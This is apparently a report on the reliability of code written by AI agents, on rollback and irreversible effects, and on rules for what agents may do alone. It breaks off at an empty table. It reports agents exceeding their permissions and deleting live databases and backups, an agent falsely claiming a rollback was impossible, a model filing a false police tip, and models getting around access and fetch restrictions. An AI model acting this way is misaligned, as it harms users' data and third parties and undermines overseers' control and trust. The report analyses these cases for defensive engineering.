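| How the researchers counted Devin's code | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each line counts once, without the pdfme pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
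| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Each line counts once, only pull requests followed for at least eight months | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

How researchers calculate the interval matters even more. Reformatting a file can change 500 lines in one commit, and a simple calculation treats those lines as 500 independent pieces of evidence, although they reflect a single decision. Treating lines as independent made the interval for Devin's code about 50 times too narrow. With the simple calculation, Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, that number fell to three, and about a third of the shuffles produced three or more.

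The comparison within projects avoids some of these problems but has little data, because only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code. It could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third of the human rate or more than three times that rate. So the finding of no significant difference doesn't mean that the two are equally durable.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the published studies' methods to their own data, as closely as they could. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant difference from human code when they grouped all agents together. The differences between agents that Popescu and colleagues and Kraishan had reported mostly disappeared when Rahman and colleagues compared code within the same project. The only exception was Copilot's code, which lasted longer.

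Part of the disagreement also comes from studying different agents. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code but only 843 recognisable commits by Codex. AIDev, the collection of pull requests that Rahman and colleagues used, has 814,522 pull requests by Codex but only 5,137 by Claude Code. A study of commits therefore covers mostly Claude Code's work and hardly any of Codex's.

All the pull requests in Rahman and colleagues' data date from before August 2025, so the agents that wrote them were much weaker than those of late 2026. The pull requests classed as human also weren't all written without AI. In a sample of them, an estimated 5.5% showed signs that AI had written the code or its description.

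### Are the later changes repairs?

Lines of code can be changed for reasons other than faults. Rahman and colleagues used three language models to classify the 5,303 commits that first changed the lines in their data, then corrected the results for the models' known errors. About 24% of the commits fixed a defect, for supervised agents, Devin and people alike. The rest added features, tidied the code or prevented future problems.

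Simple keyword searches gave less reliable answers. One commit message began with "fix:", but the commit only reformatted 128 lines written by Devin to pass an automatic style check. A keyword rule counts this as a bug fix. In the researchers' earlier study, a rule that looked for "auth", as in "authentication", also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits.

Xia and Miller found that agents' lines need 49% more corrective changes, but this result may depend on how commits are labelled. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the hazard ratio was 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with language models' labels, and neither was significant. Xia and Miller's labels seem better than the keyword rules, since they agreed closely with a person's on 100 commits.

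The 24% figure doesn't refute Xia and Miller's result, because it is a share of commits and theirs is a rate per line. One repair can change a single line or a thousand. The more reliable labels, Xia and Miller's result, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' count of verified fixes all point towards more repairs for agents' code. It is therefore somewhat more likely than not that agents' code in 2025 needed more repairs than human code, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

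### Who repairs agents' code?

Two studies seem to contradict each other about who maintains agent-written code. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the 1,543 later commits to files that agents had created. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code made 70% of the fixes.

Both can be right, because Sawada and colleagues counted every change and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only verified fixes within 30 days. Take 1,000 agent-written pull requests, and suppose that 500 later changes follow, 45 of which are verified fixes:

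| | All later changes | Verified fixes only |
|---|---|---|
| Made by agents | 75 | 31 |
| Made by people | 425 | 14 |
| Agents' share | 15% | 69% |

Rahman and colleagues' data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't show which changes were verified fixes. People made 88% of the commits that first changed agents' lines. Within 30 days of the merge, agents made 13% of the follow-up pull requests for supervised agents' code and 26% of those for Devin's. When an agent changed agent-written code, it had nearly always written that code itself. Xia and Miller also found that agents made almost half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines, much more than their share of all later commits in the other studies.

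The human share is probably overestimated, because a commit under a person's name may contain an agent's work. When Rahman and colleagues also counted commits that named an agent as co-author, the human share fell from 88% to 84%. It may be lower still in late 2026, since agents now open far more pull requests.

In the Linux kernel, developers repaired their own faults much sooner than other people did. Devin also returned to its own code after a median of 2.8 days, compared with 42 days for Copilot. In a sample of 20 of these changes by Devin, 14 continued the original task or were the next step in a series of similar tasks, so the short median isn't evidence that Devin repairs faults quickly.

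### Why a low revert rate is weak evidence of safety

Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and even then they may fix it another way. The revert rate is therefore the product of three numbers:

**revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that developers revert**

In this invented example, agents' code has more faults but a lower revert rate:

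| | People's changes | Agents' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty | 100 | 150 |
| Noticed within a month | 60 | 30 |
| Reverted | 30 | 15 |
| Reverts per 1,000 changes | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Faults nobody has noticed | 40 | 120 |

The agents' revert rate is half the human rate, although three times as many of their faults are still live and unnoticed. Developers could notice a smaller share of agents' faults if no one who understands the code is watching it. They could also revert a smaller share, because an agent can write a fix in minutes. But they may revert an agent's change more readily than a colleague's. The published revert rates don't separate these effects.

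In Gupta's data, a higher bug rate didn't always come with a higher revert rate. Greptile's reviewer flagged real but non-critical bugs about 20% more often per line in Claude's pull requests than in people's, but developers reverted Claude's a third less often. Devin had the fewest critical bugs per line but the highest revert rate. Gupta suggests that Devin may sometimes complete the wrong task, which developers would revert even if the code had no bugs. The reviewer flags problems before code is merged, so pull request authors may have fixed many of them by then.

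How long code lasts is also weak evidence. A line can survive because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because its fault hasn't had a visible effect yet. The code behind the Linux kernel's 19-year netfilter leak would have looked durable in a study of code survival.

### Does anyone measure time to detection?

Xia and Miller's count of lines changed by bug fixes is the closest result to a time to detection. It covers the time from the code's merge to the merge of a repair, so it includes the time taken to write the repair. It also counts correct lines that a repair happened to change.

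The difference they found, 4.0% of agent lines against 2.7% of human lines after 180 days, has two possible explanations with opposite implications for safety. Suppose that 6% of human lines are faulty and that developers repair 45% of those within 180 days, which gives the 2.7%:

| Explanation | Agent lines that are faulty | Repaired within 180 days | Still faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents make more mistakes, and developers find them equally fast | 8.9% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
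| Agents make as many mistakes as people, and developers find them faster | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

The share of human lines that are still faulty, 3.3%, falls between the two. Researchers would need to know how many faults remain to tell the explanations apart, and nobody knows that number.

The timing of the repairs is inconclusive. Lines in both groups needed repairs most often in the first few weeks after the merge. The gap between agents and people appeared early and then stayed roughly constant, which suggests that many of the extra repairs fixed faults that were easy to notice. But Xia and Miller found no clear change in the hazard ratio between the first 21 days and the later period.

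These studies are all too short to reveal faults that last for years, as many in the Linux kernel did. Claude Code's first commits in the census date from March 2025, so by December 2026 its oldest faults had been live for at most 21 months.

It is also hard to tell at merge time which changes will need attention. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found only minor differences at merge time between pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't. They cite an earlier study in which a model used the code itself to predict which changes developers would later modify. Given one change that developers later modified and one they didn't, the model would pick out the modified one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A team that used such a model to choose which changes to monitor would still miss many of the faulty ones.

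## Which effects of a change cannot be rolled back?

A rollback restores the old code, but it doesn't bring back records that the faulty code deleted or recall emails that it sent. Faster detection can't reverse these effects either, but it can prevent more of them.

How hard an effect is to undo depends mostly on where it is:

| Where the effect is | How to undo it | Examples | What may remain |
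|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Revert the commit | A wrong discount rule | Conflicts with later changes |
| Running version | Redeploy an earlier version or switch off a flag | A website that returns errors | Devices that no longer start |
| Stored data | Restore a backup or repair the records | Deleted orders, a changed database format | Gaps where no good copy exists |
| Outside world | Often nothing, sometimes a correction or refund | Sent messages, payments, leaked passwords | Whatever people read, copied or did in the meantime |

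One change can have effects in every row. If the online shop's discount fault had also saved wrong totals and emailed wrong receipts, reverting the change and redeploying would have fixed the checkout, but someone would still have had to correct the saved orders, and customers would have kept the wrong receipts.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes, and Byteflare's Japanese copy of an Anthropic post gives three examples. One agent deleted branches from a shared Git repository, which a developer with a recent copy can usually restore. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Someone could have copied the token before the uploaded file was deleted, so the safe remedy is to revoke the token. A third tried to run a migration, which changes a database's structure, on a live database, where a mistake can require restoring a backup.

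### An update withdrawn in 78 minutes

Redeploying an earlier version works only on machines that can still receive it. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells Falcon, a program that runs on customers' computers and regularly downloads new information about threats. The company released a faulty update for Windows at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update made Falcon read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike reverted the update at 05:27, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports.

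By then the update had reached 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but it included machines in hospitals and airlines. Many were stuck in a loop, because each restart loaded the faulty file and crashed the machine before it could download the corrected one. For machines that could not stay online, CrowdStrike's customer alert *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave a workaround that required an administrator to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

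A faulty file for CrowdStrike's Falcon software was available for 78 minutes, but some customers felt its effects for days. Many systems were back within hours, and the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows machines running Falcon were online again as of the evening of 29 July, nearly 11 days after the release. Releasing the file to a small group of machines first (a canary release) would probably have helped more than withdrawing it faster, because only those machines would have crashed.

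Mobile apps have a similar problem, because the faulty version stays on each phone until the phone's owner installs another. paddo notes that developers can't roll back a mobile release, and recommends putting risky changes behind a feature flag that is switched off at release.

### Agents that deleted data

The best-known early case of an agent destroying data happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service where people build programs with an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives, and then reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one, and it worked because Replit still had an earlier version of the data.

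The most thoroughly reported case of 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on 25 April, the day after it happened. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains how a mistake in staging, a test copy of the system, reached the live data:

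1. The agent had access to a token that also worked outside staging.
2. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.
3. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
4. The command deleted a whole storage volume, which held both the live database and its backups.

An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data, but restored it within days, apparently in full. Particle News, a news aggregator, says the data came from Railway's off-site disaster backups.

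In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test database, according to Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Backups saved only part of the data.

| Case | What the agent deleted | What came back | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | The deleted data | The service had kept an earlier version |
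| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database and its backups | Apparently everything | The hosting company had separate copies |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | A live database | Part of the data | The backups were incomplete |

In all three cases, the outcome depended on which copies survived. An agent's own account of what can be recovered is poor evidence, as Lemkin found. The PocketOS agent's instructions included safety rules, but these did not prevent the deletion. The agent listed the rules it had broken in what Crane calls a confession.

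*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions other cases, including an agent that responded to a warning by deleting 87 database tables and another that deleted a hosted database and its snapshots. Madden argues that these are failures of tools rather than of agents. Prisma, which published the post, sells database tools and may benefit from this argument, but Crane also blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Agents do make these mistakes, though better tools can make them recoverable.

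Some reported losses are of ordinary files. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'I broke something'*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another folder. A program that deletes the outer folder and follows the junction can empty both. Tom's Hardware reported the loss of months of editing work in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, and of a year of lecture notes along with a syllabus in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

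At these speeds, quick detection is little help. If the agent deleted the 48,000 files at a steady rate, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost nearly 5,000.

These cases don't show how often agents destroy data, because people write about major losses but rarely about files they quickly restored.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was a police site with a tip form, which the model filled in, saying it might have information.

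The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The harm was small because the spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, had kept the tip from being forwarded to an officer. The police could delete the record, but if a detective had followed up the tip or a family had heard of it, deleting the record would not have undone that.

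Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such incidents into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages the model could fetch

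Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Some involved US government websites, and the company notified each agency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access can prevent further submissions but doesn't retract earlier ones.

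The model was using a website rather than writing code, but agent-written code can have the same kind of effect. A test that submits a form will send real messages if someone runs it against the live site.

### One database change, done two ways

Teams can plan some changes so that the old version keeps working. This matters most for databases, because a new version of a program often stores data in a format that the old one can't read. A feature flag doesn't help if the team has already deleted a column (a field in a database table) that the old code needs. paddo advises adding the new format before removing the old one, and keeping both working "long enough to change your mind".

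Suppose an online shop has 50,000 customers and stores each address as a single line of text. An agent writes a change that splits the line into street, city and postcode, but a fault in the code drops the flat number from 2% of addresses. The shop deploys the change on Monday at 10:00 and notices the fault a day later, after 400 customers have entered new addresses.

The migration splits every address and deletes the old column in one step. On Tuesday the team redeploys the old version, which fails immediately because it reads the deleted column. Restoring Monday's backup over the live database would bring the column back but erase a day of orders, so the team loads the backup into a second database and copies the 50,000 original addresses from there.

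The 400 new addresses are not in the backup. About eight of them have lost a flat number, and no copy of the original text exists. The team can't tell which ones, because many addresses never had a flat number, so it has to ask all 400 customers to check.

**In stages**, the shop makes the same change as five smaller ones:

1. Add the three new columns. The old version ignores them.
2. Deploy a version that saves each new address in both formats but still reads the old one.
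3. Copy the existing addresses into the new columns, join the parts back together and compare them with the original text.
4. Deploy a version that reads the new columns but still saves both formats.
5. After a month without problems, stop saving the old format and delete its column.

The comparison in step 3 would reveal about 1,000 mismatches before the shop used any of the new data. If the team skipped the comparison and noticed the fault during step 4, it could redeploy the previous version, and every original address would still be there. But any parcels already sent to incomplete addresses would still be lost or delayed.

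Step 5 is hard to undo, so the staged method protects only against faults that someone notices within the month, and many faults go unnoticed for much longer. Keeping the old column longer gives more protection but requires more storage and extra code. The staged method also takes several deployments instead of one, although agents can reduce the effort involved.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

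Delayed deletion applies the same principle to data. When a program deletes something, the system hides it and erases it only after a set period. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the kind of command that the agent had used. Recovery depends on this condition:

**time to detection + time to start the recovery < time the old copy is kept**

A 48-hour delay would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss almost immediately. It wouldn't help with a clean-up program that mistakenly deletes a few records every night and goes unnoticed for three months. The delay also has to apply to every way of deleting data, and the agent must not be able to skip it.

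Backups can cover longer periods, but each one restores the data only as they were when the team made it. With one backup a day, a failure at a random time loses 12 hours of new data on average. If the shop takes 600 orders a day, that is about 300 orders. Backups also copy any errors already in the data, so if a program has been corrupting records for 60 days and the shop keeps backups for 30, every backup contains corrupted records.

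The backups must also be kept where the agent cannot delete them, unlike at PocketOS. It is safer to store copies under a separate account whose login details the agent never receives. The team should also test that the copies can be restored, since otherwise it may not discover that a backup is incomplete until it needs it.

### Compensating for an effect

A program can sometimes compensate for an effect it can't undo. In 1987, database researchers developed a method for this called a saga, which breaks a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

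When a customer places an order at the online shop, the program charges their card, reserves the item and then books a courier. If the booking fails, the program releases the item and refunds the payment. The shop may still have paid a card-processing fee, and the customer has had the trouble of a failed order.

The team also has to write and test compensating actions beforehand so that they work when needed. According to *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky actions by agents, the agent system *SagaLLM* has a language model plan the compensating actions when it sets up the task. This saves programmers work, but the model can make mistakes in the compensating actions as well as in the steps they are meant to repair.

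*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes compensation from exact restoration. Exact restoration has three requirements: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever made the change can write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion did not meet the second requirement, because only Railway could restore the data.

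### Undo systems for agents

Researchers have built several systems that let an agent return to an earlier point in its work. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between restoring the agent's state, meaning the conversation and information it works from, and restoring the state of the world. The system can always restore the agent's state by cutting the record back to an earlier point, but it can restore the state of the world only after some actions.

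If a system restores only the files, the agent's record still contains edits that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for requesting a rollback, which requires a reason. The agent then returns to the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong.

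*STRATUS*, which *POLAR* also describes, uses a separate "Undo Agent" that records the actions taken so far. The system treats each repair as a unit and keeps or undoes it based on a measure of severity.

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can make its effects on outside systems worse. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, fails at its next task and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. Its record no longer shows the payment, so it pays again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects and restricts what a restored agent may retry.

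Even when the earlier state is available, putting it back can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file:

| Method | If a colleague has since edited another paragraph | If a colleague has since edited the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved file | Erases the colleague's edit | Erases the colleague's edit |
| Put it back only if the file hasn't changed since | Leaves the agent's edit in place | Leaves the agent's edit in place |
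| Three-way merge, as in a Git revert | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the conflict for a person |

Similar problems appeared in other tests. Removing a database table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added later. Git's usual way of undoing a commit did not fully restore the earlier state when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. These tests were small, used invented data, and included no edits during a recovery, so they show how undo can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

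*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and finds that undoing effects outside the system is rarer still. One reason is that systems keep poor records. For example, an agent might save a false bank account number from a fraudulent email and use it for three payments. Correcting the agent's memory would not identify those payments unless the system had recorded which ones relied on that number.

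### How many agent actions are irreversible?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), the largest published measurement, found that about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message, from customers who use Claude through Anthropic's API.

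Claude classified each call based on its context, including the instructions and the earlier conversation. The researchers checked the results against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the customers' data by hand.

The low percentage doesn't mean that irreversible actions are rare in a long task. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one:

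**1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.55**

Real calls aren't independent, since an agent that answers customers may send emails all day while one that edits code may never send any. The sample also gives more weight to tasks with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Some of the supposedly irreversible actions may have been simulations, which Claude could not always recognise. The data end in early 2026 and cover only Anthropic's models.

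Waghmare and Sufi counted available tools instead of actions taken. They rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software:

| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0, which includes tools that only read | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, exact restoration possible | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensation leaves an acceptable difference | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, which includes destructive operations in a closed system | 39 | 7.3% |
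| R4, which includes sending content to outsiders | 115 | 21.5% |

The 21.5% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.8%, because it counts each tool once, no matter how often agents use it. A tool that can do several things also gets the rating for its broadest effect, unless a rule covers the narrower use.

These ratings are also uncertain. AI helped draft them, and one of the two authors then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of the 148 tools reviewed, only 75 kept their original rating, while 67 got a higher one and six got a lower one. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the result.

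A command alone often doesn't show whether its effects can be rolled back. The PocketOS agent's delete command named a storage volume but didn't show whether Railway had another copy. For the first few days, PocketOS's founder believed the data were gone. A classifier could have labeled the deletion irreversible based on the command alone, but recoverable if it also had information about the off-site backups.

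## How should detection speed and reversibility limit what agents may do alone?

An agent should merge and deploy code on its own only when the team would notice a mistake quickly and could undo it completely. If either condition fails, a person should approve the change first. Current coding agents restrict many actions that are hard to undo, but their default settings don't depend on how long a fault would go unnoticed.

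### How many faults are live at once?

Little's law, a formula from the study of queues, relates the number of unnoticed faults to the time it takes to notice them. Under this law, the average number of customers in a queue equals their arrival rate times the average time each one stays. Little proved the result in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) describes how it became widely known by his name.

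Applied to code, the customers are faults, which arrive when someone merges them and leave when someone notices them:

**unnoticed faults = faults merged per day × mean days to detection**

Suppose agents merge 1,000 changes a day and 1% of them are faulty, which adds ten faults a day:

| Mean time to detection | Unnoticed faults at any time |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4 |
| 2 days | 20 |
| 30 days | 300 |
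| 2.1 years, Qu's mean for the Linux kernel | About 7,700 |

Qu's mean includes the time developers took to write each repair, so the last row also covers some faults that people had noticed but not yet fixed. To get the total number of live faults, a team would add the time to rollback in every row.

The formula also gives a limit on how many changes the team can merge each day. If the team will tolerate 100 unnoticed faults, it can merge 5,000 changes a day when detection takes two days on average, but only 13 a day when it takes 2.1 years.

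*Little's Law and Related Results* (Wolff, 2011) explains that the law uses the average over all customers, so the formula needs the mean. Suppose the team notices nine of each day's ten faults after one day and the tenth after 1,000 days. The median detection time is one day, which would suggest ten unnoticed faults, but the real number is 9 × 1 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,009.

Unnoticed faults take nearly three years to reach that number. After 30 days there are only 39, and every fault the team has found took one day to find. The team would calculate a mean detection time of one day and conclude that it had ten unnoticed faults. Many teams that use agents are at this early stage, so they can learn little about slow detections from a short record of quick ones.

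Wolff also covers an extension of the law, H = λG, which replaces each customer's time with a cost. For faults, it means that the average harm per day equals the number of faults merged per day times the average harm per fault. Suppose each fault costs $5 an hour while it is live, and one in 100 also destroys data worth $50,000:

| | Detection after two days | Detection after one hour |
|---|---|---|
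| Cost while live, per fault | $240 | $5 |
| Lost data, averaged over all faults | $500 | $500 |
| Ten faults a day | $7,400 | $5,050 |

Detecting faults 48 times as fast prevents less than a third of the harm. A rule based on detection speed alone would therefore be too permissive about changes that can destroy data.

### When agents make the same mistake

Little's law holds even when faults arrive in bursts, but many other safety calculations assume that faults are independent. An average of ten faults a day could mean ten unrelated faults every day, or 1,000 copies of one mistake every 100 days with none in between. Agents built on the same model could produce the second pattern if, for example, the model is wrong about how a popular library handles dates.

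Shared mistakes also weaken automated review. Suppose 1% of an agent's changes are faulty. If a reviewing agent's errors are unrelated to the first agent's and it misses 10% of the faults, one faulty change gets through for every 1,000 changes submitted. If both agents rely on the same model and the reviewer misses 60% of the faults because it makes the same mistakes, six get through.

Some products already make this arrangement possible. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended its AI reviewer, Copilot, to pull requests from bots, including those from Copilot's own coding agent. Five days later, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could let Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires. GitHub is stricter about people, since its *Review output from Copilot* doesn't let the person who asked Copilot for a change supply a required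 approval.

Shared mistakes have one advantage. Once the team finds one copy, it can search for the same pattern and remove the rest.

### An error budget for unreviewed merges

Reliability engineers already use a limit that tightens after failures, called an error budget. It is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period before the team stops releasing changes. The team sets a target, called a service level objective, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and may therefore fail 1,000 of them.

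Thurgood wrote this sample policy for Google's guide to reliability engineering. Its main rules are:

- While the service meets its target, releases go ahead as usual.
- If it has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the highest priority.
- If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and give top priority to at least one task that addresses the cause.

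Thurgood reports that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, which is why halting releases helps. Google Cloud describes a more gradual policy, in which engineers first receive an alert and then ask the developers for help. They block releases only when the 30-day error budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

A team could apply the same idea to code that agents merge without human review. The budget should measure harm, because a count of failures treats a five-minute fault like a five-month one. Suppose the online shop allows such code to spoil 1,000 orders in any four weeks:

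| Faults noticed in the past four weeks | Orders spoiled |
|---|---|
| 30 faults, each live for half an hour at 20 orders an hour | 300 |
| One fault, live for ten days at 3 orders an hour | 720 |
| Total | 1,020 |

The shop has exceeded its budget, so a person must now approve every change an agent makes until enough of these faults are more than four weeks old. Agents can still revert faulty changes without approval, since making them wait would prolong the harm.

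The shop should count all of a fault's harm toward the day someone notices it. If a fault did steady damage for 200 days and the shop counted only the last 28, it would miss 86% of the damage.

A budget can count only the harm people notice. An unused budget may mean that the code is good or that the monitoring is poor, so the team needs another rule for faults it would probably miss.

### Which changes could an agent make alone?

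The table below illustrates such a rule. It is not an established standard, and a team would have to choose its own thresholds.

| | Team would notice within an hour | Team would notice within a week | Fault could last for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team can undo everything within an hour** | Agent merges and deploys alone | Agent merges alone and releases in stages, and people check a sample | A person reviews the change before the merge |
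| **Team can undo it with extra work, such as restoring data** | Agent acts alone if the team has tested the recovery and the agent can't delete the backups | A person approves the deployment | A person reviews the change, and the team keeps the old data until an audit |
| **Nobody can fully undo it** | A person approves each action | A person approves each action | Two people approve, or one person and an independent check |

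For the online shop, the table would give these results:

| Change | Likely detection | Undoing it | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkout layout behind a feature flag | Within an hour, because orders fall | Switch off the flag | Agent alone |
| New wording on a help page | Within a week, from readers | Revert and deploy | Agent alone, with a sample checked |
| New tax calculation | Months later, in an audit | Correct the records and refund customers | A person reviews it |
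| Email to all customers | Within an hour, from replies | Impossible | A person approves it |
| New release of the checkout package | Within a week, from other shops | Other shops must act too | A person approves it |

Waiting periods could make the last case less dangerous, but only for shops that use them.

The team, not the agent, should decide which column a change belongs in. If nobody knows how long a fault in the change would go unnoticed, it belongs in the right-hand column. The team can get better evidence of that time by putting known faults into a test copy of the system and recording when its alarms go off.

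A team can also let its agents do more alone if it improves detection. If the shop compares its tax totals with a separate calculation every hour, it will notice most errors in the code that calculates tax that day. Undoing them will also take less work because fewer orders will be wrong.

The rule has to cover settings and data as well as code. paddo describes a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, and the resulting file was too large for another program, which crashed. The outage lasted nearly six hours. A review of the program's latest code changes would not have caught the trigger. paddo notes that teams often manage settings outside the process they use for code, with less review.

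Some companies already let software decide when to roll back a release. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them for failing their checks. The service stayed more than 99.999% reliable. Stripe has not said how many rollbacks were false alarms. This matters because a rollback needs good evidence, as Google found with automatic reverts.

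### What the Linux kernel and Amazon require

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires a person to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code, and they must never themselves send anything to the kernel's developers. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a 2025 maintainers' meeting, after which Sasha Levin promised to write it down but not to enforce it.

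This strictness suits the kernel, where faults can last for years and nobody can withdraw every installed copy. But the amount of checking depends more on how AI was involved than on what a fault would do. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* exempt spelling corrections and mechanical renaming, and tell contributors to expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of the patch. Maintainers may also ask for extra tests or reject a patch outright.

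Contributors disclose an AI model's help in an "Assisted-by" line. They used to name the model, but Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming models gave software companies "free advertising" and added little useful information. The kernel adopted the change in July. If a model is found to repeatedly make a particular mistake, developers can no longer use these lines to find other patches it helped write.

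Amazon's policy is in dispute. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week, including a six-hour outage, led to this. An internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed that reference before the meeting about them.

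Amazon called the report of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's error do more damage than it should have.

The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a different measure, also from internal documents. For 90 days, Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. This measure would fit Amazon's denial if the extra checks applied to everyone's changes.

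One reported rule, senior approval for all AI-assisted changes, would cover a spelling correction on an internal page but not a dangerous change that an engineer wrote by hand. The other, extra checks on 335 critical systems, would concentrate effort where a fault does the most harm, whoever wrote the code.

### What coding agents may do by default

The main coding agents now take many actions without asking. When Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in 2026, the agent asked by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions. In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier checks the riskier actions before they run. OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals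 & security*.

| Agent | What it may do without asking | What it may not do by default |
|---|---|---|
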